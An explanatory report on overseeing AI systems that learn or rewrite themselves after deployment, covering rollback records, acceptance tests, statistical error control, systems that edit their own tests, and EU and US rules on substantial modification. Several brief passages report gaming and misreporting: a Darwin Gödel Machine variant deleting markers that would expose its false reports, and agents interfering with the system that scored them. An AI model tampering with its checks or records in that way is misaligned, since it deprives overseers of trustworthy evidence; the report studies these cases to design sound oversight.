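An owner can restore an earlier version only if they can identify it. A name and a date are enough to identify a frozen model. In practice, even frequent learning happens in steps, so a script that saves a checkpoint each night can separate the versions of a model that learns continuously, although the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that such a model has no natural boundary between versions. Identifying a version of a whole agent is harder, because a checkpoint number identifies only the weights, and the agent's behaviour also depends on its self-description, memory, skills, code and settings.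 A complete version record therefore needs identifiers for the weights and each of these other parts, all taken at the same moment. If the model runs on another company's servers, the owner also depends on that company to keep the old model available.

The owner also needs to know what each change was based on. Mao and colleagues keep a history for each skill that records where it came from, how the agent revised it, what earlier checks found, and what happened when the agent used it. In their deployment checklist, Shao and colleagues recommend a log that nobody can alter, clear labels for versions known to be safe, and a tested restoration procedure.

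Suppose a new clerk starts charging hotel bills to the wrong account on day 40, and an auditor discovers this on day 90. The owner could restore the version of the system from day 39, but would lose fifty days of useful corrections from everyone else. With good records, the owner could instead start from day 39 and rerun the fifty updates without the clerk's mistakes. That requires keeping the corrections, which may conflict with a duty to delete personal data.

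Undoing a change also requires restoring every layer it affected. When MOSS restores OpenClaw's last working program, it keeps the user's memory. That is reasonable within the first 90 seconds, but after several weeks the old program would be working with notes that the faulty one had written. If the agent has trained on its notes, deleting them does not remove what training stored in the weights, as Irregular's demonstration with a secret showed. Restoring the software also cannot recover money the agent has already paid out.

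The original cause may still be there. If the owner returned the customer-service agent to round 50 and customers kept giving high ratings for refunds, it would probably learn the same behavior again. The owner can correct the ratings and, if the generator is fixed, expect the same update procedure to produce a better result. But if the generator is editable, the procedure may have changed since day 39, and if the owner restores only the assistant, the altered procedure will start changing it again that night. The owner therefore also needs earlier versions of the generator, stored where the system cannot edit them. Otherwise the system could damage the records needed to repair it, much as one variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that would have exposed its false reports.

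## Tests that a change must pass before it takes effect

An acceptance test can stop a bad change before it takes effect, whereas a rollback helps only after somebody has noticed the damage. The test uses evidence about the current and proposed versions to accept or reject the change. For the invoice assistant, the evidence might be 1,000 invoices for which the owner knows the right account. The test might require the new version to get more of them right than the current one.

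A test that a change must pass before it takes effect can let a harmful change through by luck or block a useful one. It can also measure something other than what the owner cares about. Its results can become less informative as the test is reused. If the system can edit the test, a pass may not be evidence that the change is good.

### The Gödel machine

The strictest evidence is a mathematical proof, which the Gödel machine requires before any change. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, sets out how it would work:

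1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs.
2. It also holds a set of axioms, which are statements it treats as true. They describe its hardware, its own starting code, how its surroundings may respond, and its utility, such as the total reward it can expect over its remaining life.
3. The proof searcher produces possible rewrites, each with an attempted proof.
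4. A proof counts only if it shows that making this rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching further.
5. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

Under the comparison in step 4, a rewrite that would improve the machine still fails if waiting has higher expected utility. Utility also covers the machine's whole future, so a new proof searcher must be worth having after counting all the later rewrites it would lead to. The Gödel machine is therefore an editable generator in which changes to the test must also pass the test.

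The proofs are hard to find. Schmidhuber's examples are simple, such as showing that a subroutine twice as fast saves more time than it takes to install. For the invoice assistant, the axioms would have to describe which invoices will arrive, how clerks will respond, and how a change to millions of weights will alter the answers. Nobody knows how to write such axioms. The machine also can't adopt an improvement unless it can prove the benefit within its time and memory limits. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people cannot do much either. This doesn't convincingly defend the method in practice, because engineers adopt useful changes every day based on tests.

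### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

Even with good axioms, a system has trouble approving a successor that reasons the way it does. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that may act only after proving some statement A. To save time, it builds an assistant that uses the same axioms and rules, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can now conclude that A is provable, but it still has to prove A. To infer A from its provability, the machine would need the premise that whatever its axioms can prove is true.

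Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. If a consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if A is provable, then A is true", it can already prove A. If the machine could prove that sentence for every A, including "0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1, and its axioms would be inconsistent. The machine therefore has to fetch the assistant's proof and check it line by line, even though it can already prove that the check will succeed.

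A successor is harder to check than an assistant because it will act on proofs that nobody has found yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. A machine can sometimes prove that a successor with weaker axioms is sound, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

Partial workarounds exist. Weaver notes that the designer could let the machine act on "A is provable" as well as on A. That solves the assistant's case, but the machine might prove "A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half, and then it still could not act. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle by dropping some standard assumptions. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the known results cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept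 any outcome above a threshold.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and it sketches some basic positive results for such agents. But if each change carries even a small risk, the risks add up, and proof was meant to solve that problem because a proof is as reliable as its axioms however many changes follow. The post that announced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* argues that a self-modifying system should not run a separate risk of catastrophe at every change.

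### Why no automatic test is perfect

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test that always finishes can accept every useful change and reject every harmful one for all possible programs. A test can achieve either goal alone by accepting everything or rejecting everything. It can't achieve both because a program can contain its own description, like the self-copying program in Thompson's lecture. The program can therefore run the acceptance test on itself and do the opposite of what the result implies. If it works badly when accepted and well when rejected, the test is wrong in both cases.

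Adding randomness to the test doesn't help. Keeping the test's code secret makes such a program harder to write, but each decision to accept or reject a change reveals something about the rule. Moser and colleagues also show that a test based on proofs, like the Gödel machine's, must miss infinitely many real improvements. Their theorem doesn't apply to a test that includes a human decision.

This is a worst case, and an ordinary nightly update does not contain a copy of its own test. The guarantee also holds if the test uses a time limit and considers a fixed number of proposals, because it can then run every candidate and correctly measure what each achieves within the limit. The trick fails because a candidate can't run the whole test within its own share of the time.

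However, that guarantee covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that raises this score while making the system worse. Suppose a system can solve all ten of its tasks but exceeds the test's time limit on each, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the system can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. The test made no errors and nobody tried to cheat. For the invoice assistant, a similar limit might be that the test counts mistakes clerks correct the same day but omits those that only an auditor finds in December. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional evaluation with a larger limit, which would expose the loss.

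### Fifty proposals and one error budget

Most acceptance tests rely on samples, so a harmful change can pass by chance. Suppose each harmful change has a 5% chance of passing, and the system proposes 50 of them. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If only five of the 50 proposals were harmful, the chance would still be about 23%.

Testers can limit the chance that a harmful change passes by setting an error budget for the whole series of proposals and dividing it among them. With a total budget of 5% and 50 proposals, each test must give a harmful change at most a 0.1% chance of passing. The chance that any harmful change passes is then at most 50 × 0.1%, or 5%, whether or not the results are independent.

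A stricter test misses more improvements. Suppose a useful change to the invoice assistant corrects 40 old mistakes and makes 20 new ones on average across 1,000 test invoices, for a net gain of 20. A worthless change that altered as many answers would correct 30 mistakes and make 30 new ones on average, but it could show a net gain by luck. To keep the chance of accepting the worthless change to about 5%, the owner has to require a net gain of about 13, which the useful change reaches about 83% of the time. To keep that chance to 0.1%, the owner has to require a net gain of about 24, which the useful change reaches less than a third of the time. Accepting the useful change 83% of the time under the 0.1% limit would take about 2,400 test invoices.

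A system that learns indefinitely has no fixed number of proposals among which to divide a 5% allowance equally. The owner could instead give the first proposal 2.5% and each later one half the allowance of the one before, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The tenth proposal would then get about 0.005%, and soon almost nothing could pass.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) avoids this by returning spent allowance after a set period. In the paper's simulations, the expected number of bad approvals in a window of 15 rounds could not exceed 0.2. Returning allowance keeps the test usable, but it limits errors per period, not over the system's life. Over 150 rounds, up to two bad approvals could be expected. In another version, the system earns extra allowance whenever it clearly beats its previous benchmark,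 so a run of real improvements speeds up later approvals.

### Bio-creep

An error budget doesn't help if the rule permits small losses. Many rules do, because a test on a sample can't show that two versions are exactly equal, and because an owner may accept slightly lower accuracy in return for a benefit such as speed. Suppose a program that reads brain scans detects 90% of strokes, and an update may be up to 2 percentage points worse than the version it replaces. Ten updates that each lower detection by 1 point would all pass, and the program would then detect 80%. If the owner compared each update with the original instead, the third would fail, because it would detect only 87%.

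Drug researchers use "bio-creep" to mean the gradual decline that can occur when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. Feng and colleagues studied it in medical software after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting companies make some updates under a plan agreed in advance. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears. They counted an update as acceptable if neither fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose.

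In one simulation, each proposal lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Each update looked like a fair trade by itself, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. The software started at about 79% on both measures. It ended at about 72% on both when the test compared each proposal only with the last approved version, and at about 78% when the test compared each proposal with the original.

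Sometimes the latest version is a better reference than the original, though. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The software started at about 70%, so once it had improved, an update could make it much worse and still beat the original. Testing only against the original let through about 42 updates and the software finished at 75%, while testing against the latest version let through fewer than three and it finished at 80%.

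Feng and colleagues' solution compares a proposal with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and rejects it at the first failure. Combined with the error budget, this method kept the software at about 78% in the first simulation and brought it to 80% in the second.

They also designed a simulation to show the method at a disadvantage, in which a manufacturer offered large improvements in each of 20 rounds. Every method that allowed updates ended at about 80% accuracy, but the stricter one took longer to get there. Its average accuracy over the whole run was 75.3%, compared with 77.0% for testing against the latest version and 79.0% for accepting everything. In a hospital, delay would therefore also harm patients, because a better version would have diagnosed more of them correctly.

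The guarantee also depends on the patients staying much the same. In a simulation where two versions kept changing places as the better one, the strict method accepted bad updates that happened to look good at the time. Average accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 71.1% for never updating. This limitation matters a great deal because changing conditions are one of the main reasons to let a system learn after delivery. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for policies that control errors when the data shift. Feng and colleagues suggest a full review by experts every couple of years, with an automatic test for the updates in between.

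### Using the same test cases again

A test set is most informative the first time it is used. Suppose the invoice assistant's training script produces 50 candidates, each right 90% of the time, and tests them on the same 200 invoices. Chance alone will make some look better than others. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the 50 will score almost 95% on average, but it will still be right only 90% of the time on new invoices.

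Testing on the same 200 invoices for many nights has a similar effect. Each result gives the generator a little information about those invoices, so the changes that pass increasingly suit those invoices in particular. This happens faster if the generator is shown which cases it failed. The results from MOSS had this weakness because the tasks used to test the repair had also guided it.

The safest remedy is to test each proposal only on cases collected after the developer has submitted it, as Feng and colleagues do. In the invoice example, a site that handles 200 invoices a day would need five days to collect 1,000 fresh cases and 12 days to collect 2,400. The owner therefore can't run a strict test on fresh data every night, and has to update less often, accept weaker evidence or pool invoices from several customers. Another option is a reusable holdout, which keeps the test cases hidden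 and adds a little noise to the reported scores, so that each score reveals less about individual cases.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, show that a test set can be reused safely if two conditions hold. The owner must choose the whole family of permitted models and the acceptance thresholds before looking at the test data. The test set must also be large enough for its results to be close to the truth for every model in the family at once, so that the generator can pick any of them without being misled by much. Wang and colleagues are less consistent about proposals that the generator adjusts in response to test results. Their theorem covers these if they stay within the family, but in an appendix they call for fresh data or extra safeguards.

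### How much a system can change and still generalise

Wang and colleagues' main theorem concerns the size of a family of models. A model generalises if it does about as well on new cases as on those it learned from. A very flexible family can fit almost any set of examples, even ones with random answers, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model has learned anything useful.

The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. For example, each rule in a family might send every invoice above a certain amount to a manager, with the amount differing between rules. Given one invoice, some rules send it and others don't. Given two, no rule sends only the smaller one, so the VC dimension is 1.

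A system that changes itself may move from one family of models to another, so Wang and colleagues combine all the models it could reach under its own rule for accepting changes into one family. They prove that learning keeps its guarantee if and only if this combined family has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that, with enough data, the system will probably get close to the best model in the family, whatever the data look like. For example, a system that fits curves to data might add another bend whenever that raises its score. If the number of bends has a limit, the guarantee holds. Without a limit, each step can look like an improvement even as the family grows too large for any amount of data to support the guarantee.

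The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source, that the training and test data are separate, and that each error has a bounded loss. It also assumes that only one aspect of the system changes at a time, unless the limit covers all the combinations. It covers how much data learning needs, but not how much computing time.

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a test with two conditions, which they call Two-Gate. The new model must belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K. Its error on n test cases must also be lower than the old model's by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the smallest improvement worth having and ε allows for luck:

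ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here δ is the accepted probability that the test data are misleading. With high probability, every accepted change lowers the true error rate by at least τ, which also limits how many changes can pass. If the assistant starts with a 10% error rate, the best model in the family has a 4% error rate, and τ is 1 percentage point, at most six changes can pass.

If the constant factor that the formula leaves out is 1, then K = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 5% give an ε of about 10 points. A change would then have to cut errors by more than 20 points, which is impossible for an assistant with a 10% error rate. Reducing ε to half a point would take about 4 million invoices. The simpler test needed only 1,000 because it compared two particular models, while this one has to cover every model in the family at once.

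For a large neural network, the formula would probably require more data than anyone has. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such networks often generalise much better than worst-case theory predicts, so a system that loses the guarantee may still work, though this theory can't rule out failure. The theorem is more useful for distinguishing between designs. An adapter of fixed size on a frozen model has a limit, even if it is too large for the formula to be practical, whereas an agent that can keep adding code, tools and memory has no obvious limit until someone sets one.

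### When the system can edit its own test

All of these methods assume that the test stays as its designers left it. If a system accepts any change that raises its score, the easiest way to raise it may be to weaken the test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making the test unchangeable, enforcing it from outside the system, or requiring changes to the test to pass a second test. With the last option, the second test also needs protection, and they do not claim to have solved that problem.

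Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, propose four controls for systems that keep and build on their own changes. Some hold up better than others when the system can edit the test:

| Control | In the invoice assistant | If the system can edit the test |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what may change | The nightly script may change the adapter, but not the test or its own permissions | This control has already failed where it mattered most |
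| Testing before the change takes effect | A separate copy processes test invoices before the new version goes live | A pass is no longer evidence of anything |
| Independent checking and approval | Someone outside the system runs other tests and decides on release | Still works, if the outsider has separate evidence and controls the release |
| Records and recovery | A log links each version to its data, test results and approver | Still helps, if the system can't alter the log, but only after the damage |

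The tests therefore depend on the limits on what may change. Gong and colleagues apply a stricter rule to changes in the test or the update procedure, which need approval from an authority that the change cannot alter or replace. If the generator is fixed, the owner can meet this rule by keeping the test on a separate machine that the assistant cannot write to. If the generator is editable, the owner must also keep the script that calls the test there, because a script that skips the test does as much harm as one that weakens it.

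A sound test makes its own measurements. For example, it should compare the accounts ledger with the original invoices rather than rely on the assistant's report of what it entered. Keeping the test's code where the system can't change it isn't enough if the system supplies the evidence, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers showed. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation also tried to interfere with the system that scored them.

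A second checker may add less protection than expected because it can miss the same harmful changes as the first. If two checkers each miss 5% of harmful changes, only 0.25% will get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 5% will when they miss the same ones. Gong and colleagues warn that models with shared training data may have the same blind spots, so giving one model two prompts does not produce two independent checkers. A system that has learned to recognise tests, as CodeBot might, could also mislead every checker that relies on the same test.

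If the judge is a model that learns along with the system, the test can drift. Suppose the old judge gives January's assistant 80 points and the new judge gives June's assistant 85. If the new judge would give January's assistant 88, the assistant has become worse, and the score rose only because the judge became more lenient. Gong and colleagues recommend keeping saved versions and old judges so that evaluators can make this comparison. Fixed tests miss new kinds of failure, so evaluators also need new tests, with enough overlap between old and new to separate a change in the system from a change in the test.

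They also recommend keeping the proposals that the test rejected. Suppose the generator offers two changes, one that leads to harmful actions in 10% of cases and one that does so in 30%. Picking at random would give an average of 20%. If the test always picks the 30% change because it completes more tasks, selection has added 10 percentage points of risk. An owner who kept only the accepted versions would see a harmful change but could not tell whether the generator had offered a safer one.

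## When the law treats a changed system as a new one

A changed system can pass its owner's acceptance test and still fall outside its legal approval. Under European law, whether it does depends on how the change compares with what the maker assessed before the sale. The US state laws rely more on disclosure than on approval, and they differ over which changes count.

### Changes outside the original risk assessment

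In the EU, the maker of a regulated product assesses its risks before selling it. If someone later changes the product enough, the law treats it as a new product that needs a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, summarises the three conditions for this in the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules. First, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee. Second, it must create a different hazard or raise the level of risk. Third, someone must then supply the product or put it into service.

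Suppose a workshop fits a more powerful motor to a bench saw. If the manufacturer assessed the saw with both motors, the assessment already covers the change. If not, the faster blade may need a stronger guard, and the saw may count as new.

The guide, which is not binding, treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, and it lets makers skip tests on anything a change did not affect. Skipping tests is harder to justify for a trained model. Replacing the saw's motor does not change its table, but a night of training adjusts weights that the model uses for every answer. The maker may have to repeat many tests to find out which results still hold.

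### The AI Act's definition

The EU's AI Act uses the same approach for "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. A tool that ranks job applicants is covered, for example. The invoice assistant would normally fall outside both groups, so it could change every night without triggering these rules.

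Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines which later changes are substantial modifications:

substantial = unplanned and (compliance affected or purpose changed)

A change is "unplanned" if the provider did not foresee or plan for it in the initial conformity assessment. The definition can therefore exclude a large planned change and include a small unplanned one.

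A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with the same customer. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page that reproduces the law, also contains an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system "and its performance" are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A provider that plans to retrain its model every night must therefore document both the retraining and what it may do to performance.

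Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the provider must also have assessed those changes at the start. The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This description fits a fixed generator well, because a hiring tool that adjusts its rankings is still ranking applicants. It fits an editable generator less well, because an agent that rewrites its own program could easily change its software architecture, which is one of the recital's examples of a change that can make a system new.

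A provider might still bring an editable generator under the exception by setting limits on results. For example, it could promise an error rate below 10% for every group of applicants and have a separate program reject any version that exceeds it. The exception's wording does not clearly rule this out. But the promise is credible only if the system can't alter or bypass the test, and a limit on error rates would not cover a new function the agent gave itself.

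For hiring tools and most other listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. It can therefore write the limits, judge them adequate and decide whether later versions have stayed within them. Regulators can challenge these decisions, but usually only once the system is in use.

Article 15(4) also requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. Suppose managers interview only the 20 applicants whom a hiring tool ranks highest, and the tool then retrains on how well the new employees perform. If the tool wrongly ranks people with career breaks too low, it will get almost no evidence of the mistake. The employer could weaken the loop by also interviewing a few low-ranked applicants chosen at random.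 If the system ships with an editable generator, the provider would have to stop the system from removing such a safeguard.

### Later dates and missing guidance

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus left Articles 3(23), 15(4) and 43(4) unchanged, but it gave customers as well as providers a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to detect bias, under strict conditions. That could help with feedback loops in a packaged generator, because the customer often holds the data.

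The rules will apply to systems already on the market only after "significant changes in their designs", except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model to private employers in 2029 without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same.

It is unclear how this applies to a tool that retrains every night. If the generator is fixed, the vendor could argue that the training script is part of the design and only the weights have changed. That argument is much weaker if the tool rewrites the script. The exception for planned learning would also be hard to use, because the older tool never had an initial conformity assessment in which to plan the changes.

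The European Commission must publish guidelines on substantial modification, according to its *Article 96* page. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced in January that the Commission would develop practical guidance that year. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), from May, cover only whether a system is high-risk. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have issued the guidelines on substantial modification.

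### A hiring tool and five changes

Schnurr shows how much those guidelines will have to settle. In his main example, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr expects this to count as a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. He leaves four smaller changes open, but the definition suggests some likely answers:

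| Change to the hiring tool | Is it substantial? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions, staff records and video | Very likely | Whether the provider assessed these uses and functions |
| All job roles, not just entry-level ones | Unclear | How narrowly the provider defined the purpose |
| Retraining on the latest 12 months of applications | Probably not | Whether performance stays within limits set in advance |
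| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off | Probably not | Whether the provider assessed that range of settings |
| A newer general-purpose model inside the tool | Probably | Whether the provider planned and tested for replacements |

Extending the tool to all job roles is a hard case because the tool is still used for recruitment. But it ranked applicants against a profile for entry-level retail work, which may be a poor guide to choosing an accountant. If the provider assessed it only for shop jobs, the retailer has arguably changed the tool's purpose.

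For the retraining, suppose the provider promised at least 85% accuracy overall and an accuracy gap of no more than 3 percentage points between men and women. The original tool is right for 89% of men and 87% of women. After retraining, it is right for 95% of men and 85% of women. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy has risen from 88% to 90%, but the gap has grown from 2 points to 10. The change therefore no longer falls under the exception, although it would have passed a test of overall accuracy alone.

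The scoring weights in the fourth change determine how much each criterion, such as experience or test results, counts. The HR department adjusts them through controls the vendor supplied, so the vendor could foresee that customers would use them. But if the vendor tested only the default settings, the retailer's version of the tool may be outside what the assessment covered, even though the retailer changed no code or training data.

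Replacing the underlying model could count as a substantial modification even if the new model is better. Under the Blue Guide, a substantial modification must change the hazard or raise the risk, but Article 3(23) only requires that the change affects compliance. Read literally, Article 3(23) could cover a new model that makes half as many mistakes. Regulators would do better to look for changes that put compliance in doubt, since otherwise vendors might keep customers on a worse model to avoid the paperwork. Regulators should still expect vendors to test the new model, because a model that is better on average may be worse for one group.

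Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how much to include in the initial assessment. A broad assessment allows more changes later but needs more evidence at the start. For a packaged generator, the evidence would have to cover whatever the tool might learn from any customer's applicants. A customer that makes a substantial modification itself may take on the provider's legal duties.

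### Many small changes

A tool that retrains every night could change 365 times a year without any single change being substantial. Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act offers some protection because it refers to the initial assessment, and comparing a system with its original version helps to prevent bio-creep, the gradual decline that can occur when each update is only slightly worse than the last. But the article defines a substantial modification as "a change", so a provider might assess each update separately and never consider their combined effect.

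Schnurr suggests periodically reassessing whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial change. He presents this as a backstop to be weighed against the extra compliance costs, and would generally leave routine updates outside the rules. CERRE's series received support from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a light approach, although the paper states that the views are the author's own. A periodic check seems necessary for systems that learn in use. It would also help with an editable generator, because an assessor can compare the system's behaviour with that of the original version without relying on the system's own record of its changes.

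### A hospital where nobody changed the failing system

Legal tests for a single system can also miss harm that arises between systems. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications from surgery.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
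- System C watches for deterioration after surgery and raises alarms sooner for high-risk patients.
- System D uses C's results to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

A's vendor recalibrates it on newer data from more patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C may now receive scores unlike those used to validate them.

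Suppose A used to estimate a typical 80-year-old's risk at 8% when the true figure was 4%, and C uses its more sensitive alarm for anyone above 5%. After the update, A correctly gives 4%, so C switches this patient to the less sensitive alarm. Nobody had noticed that the old overestimate gave elderly patients extra protection. C may now warn nurses later, even though its code hasn't changed, and D may free the patient's bed too soon.

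The AI Act does not clearly settle this. A's change was planned, C did not change, and nobody assessed the four systems as one. Providers will have to monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, analyse how those systems interact with other AI systems. That could reveal the problem, but A's vendor may not know which systems receive A's scores. The hospital could reduce the risk by testing C on A's new scores before accepting the update.

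If A retrained itself every night, the hospital would need to repeat that test every night. An editable generator could also change what the score means, for example from the risk of death within 30 days to the risk of death within a year. Fixing the definition of each output in advance is therefore a useful limit.

### Agents with no original assessment

Comparing a changed system with an assessed version is impossible if no such version exists, and most general-purpose assistants have never had a high-risk conformity assessment. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses an assistant for all its employees, some of whom start using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. It is unclear at what point the company has turned the assistant into a high-risk hiring system.

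An agent that writes its own skills could make a change of purpose harder to notice. After several requests to summarise CVs, an agent such as OpenClaw might save a procedure for comparing applicants and reuse it whenever a manager mentions a vacancy. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider intends, so the saved procedure would not obviously change it. Schnurr warns that the rules on changes of purpose suit deliberate decisions by people better than purposes that emerge from an agent's behaviour.

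### Machines that change their own behaviour

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, deals more directly with learning. It covers "self-evolving behaviour", and its list of safety components includes ones that behave this way because they use machine learning. An example would be a camera system that stops a press when a hand comes close and keeps learning to recognise hands.

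The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as such a system evolves. The machine must not go beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The regulation also prohibits changes to settings or rules that could create a hazardous situation, including those the machine generates while learning.

This is a better basis for governing an editable generator than a list of planned updates, because the limit applies however the machine arrived at the new rule. The manufacturer still has to enforce the limit, for example with a separate circuit that stops the press whenever something crosses a light beam. That circuit would keep working even if the learning system rewrote all its own software.

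The regulation defines a substantial modification as an unplanned physical or digital change that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk and so requires new protective measures. This definition is narrower than the AI Act's, which also covers matters such as bias and human oversight.

The European Union's Omnibus removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must now add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on accuracy, feedback loops and monitoring, among others, but they do not have to reflect Article 43(4). A manufacturer of machinery that learns may therefore have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's more general reference to planned changes.

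Many factory systems will fall outside the high-risk rules. The Omnibus excludes AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, a retrained model that checks the colour of bottle caps would normally be exempt.

### Security risks from software updates

The invoice assistant is more likely to fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. The act's main duties start in December 2027. As in the AI Act, a change is substantial if it affects compliance or alters the purpose the maker assessed, but here compliance means meeting cybersecurity requirements.

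Schnurr describes draft Commission guidance on how to apply this to software updates. The maker considers whether an update creates new ways to attack the product, makes new attack scenarios possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The answer depends partly on whether the original risk assessment anticipated those risks.

A nightly update that only improved the assistant's choice of accounts would probably pass. A new skill with a script that sends invoices to an outside website might not. The approach depends on someone examining an update before release, but OpenClaw can save a skill and use it in the next turn of the conversation. A maker could assess a fixed set of tools and permissions in advance, but that assessment soon loses its value if the agent can give itself new permissions.

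### Colorado drops its exception for planned learning

Colorado's first broad AI law had an exception much like the EU's. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a change to a high-risk system did not count as an "intentional and substantial modification" if it met four conditions:

- the system continued to learn after the developer supplied it or the customer deployed it
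- the change resulted from that learning
- the customer, or a contractor working for it, had determined the change in advance during an initial impact assessment
- the technical documentation included the change

In the EU, the provider sets the limits. Colorado gave that task to the customer, who knows more about the local data but may know very little about the training script.

The exception never took effect. According to the National Law Review's *Rocky Mountain Rewrite* (2026), the governor signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, which also moved the start date from 30 June 2026 to 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans or housing. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines an intentional and substantial modification as a deliberate change that materially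 alters the system's use. Ordinary learning would rarely qualify, so an exception is less necessary.

Learning can still count as a "material update". The term includes a new version or changed model parameters, if the developer knows or should know that the change is likely to materially affect relevant outputs or performance. The developer must then notify its customers within a reasonable time. It must also keep relevant records, including version identifiers and change logs, for at least three years.

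These duties suit a vendor that releases an update every month. If a packaged generator retrains the hiring tool at 200 sites, the vendor should know that updates will affect the rankings but may not know what any particular update did. One general notice at the time of sale might satisfy the law, but customers would learn little from it about later changes.

Version records are especially important for applicants. After an unfavourable decision, an applicant can ask for information about the system, including its version number if it has one. For a tool that changes every night, the version number is useful only if the employer can still identify or restore the version that made the ranking. These duties can still be met when the generator is editable, as long as it can't alter the records, but they don't limit how the generator may change.

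The detailed rules were still in draft in late October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months to comply after the rules were published. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the deadline.

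### New frontier models in California and New York

California and New York regulate the most powerful models, whatever their use. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

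SB 53 does not define when a modification counts as substantial. It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide this. A company could sensibly compare every version with the last one it reported on, but it could also choose a rule that ignores small changes that add up over time.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and treats new and substantially modified models in a similar way.

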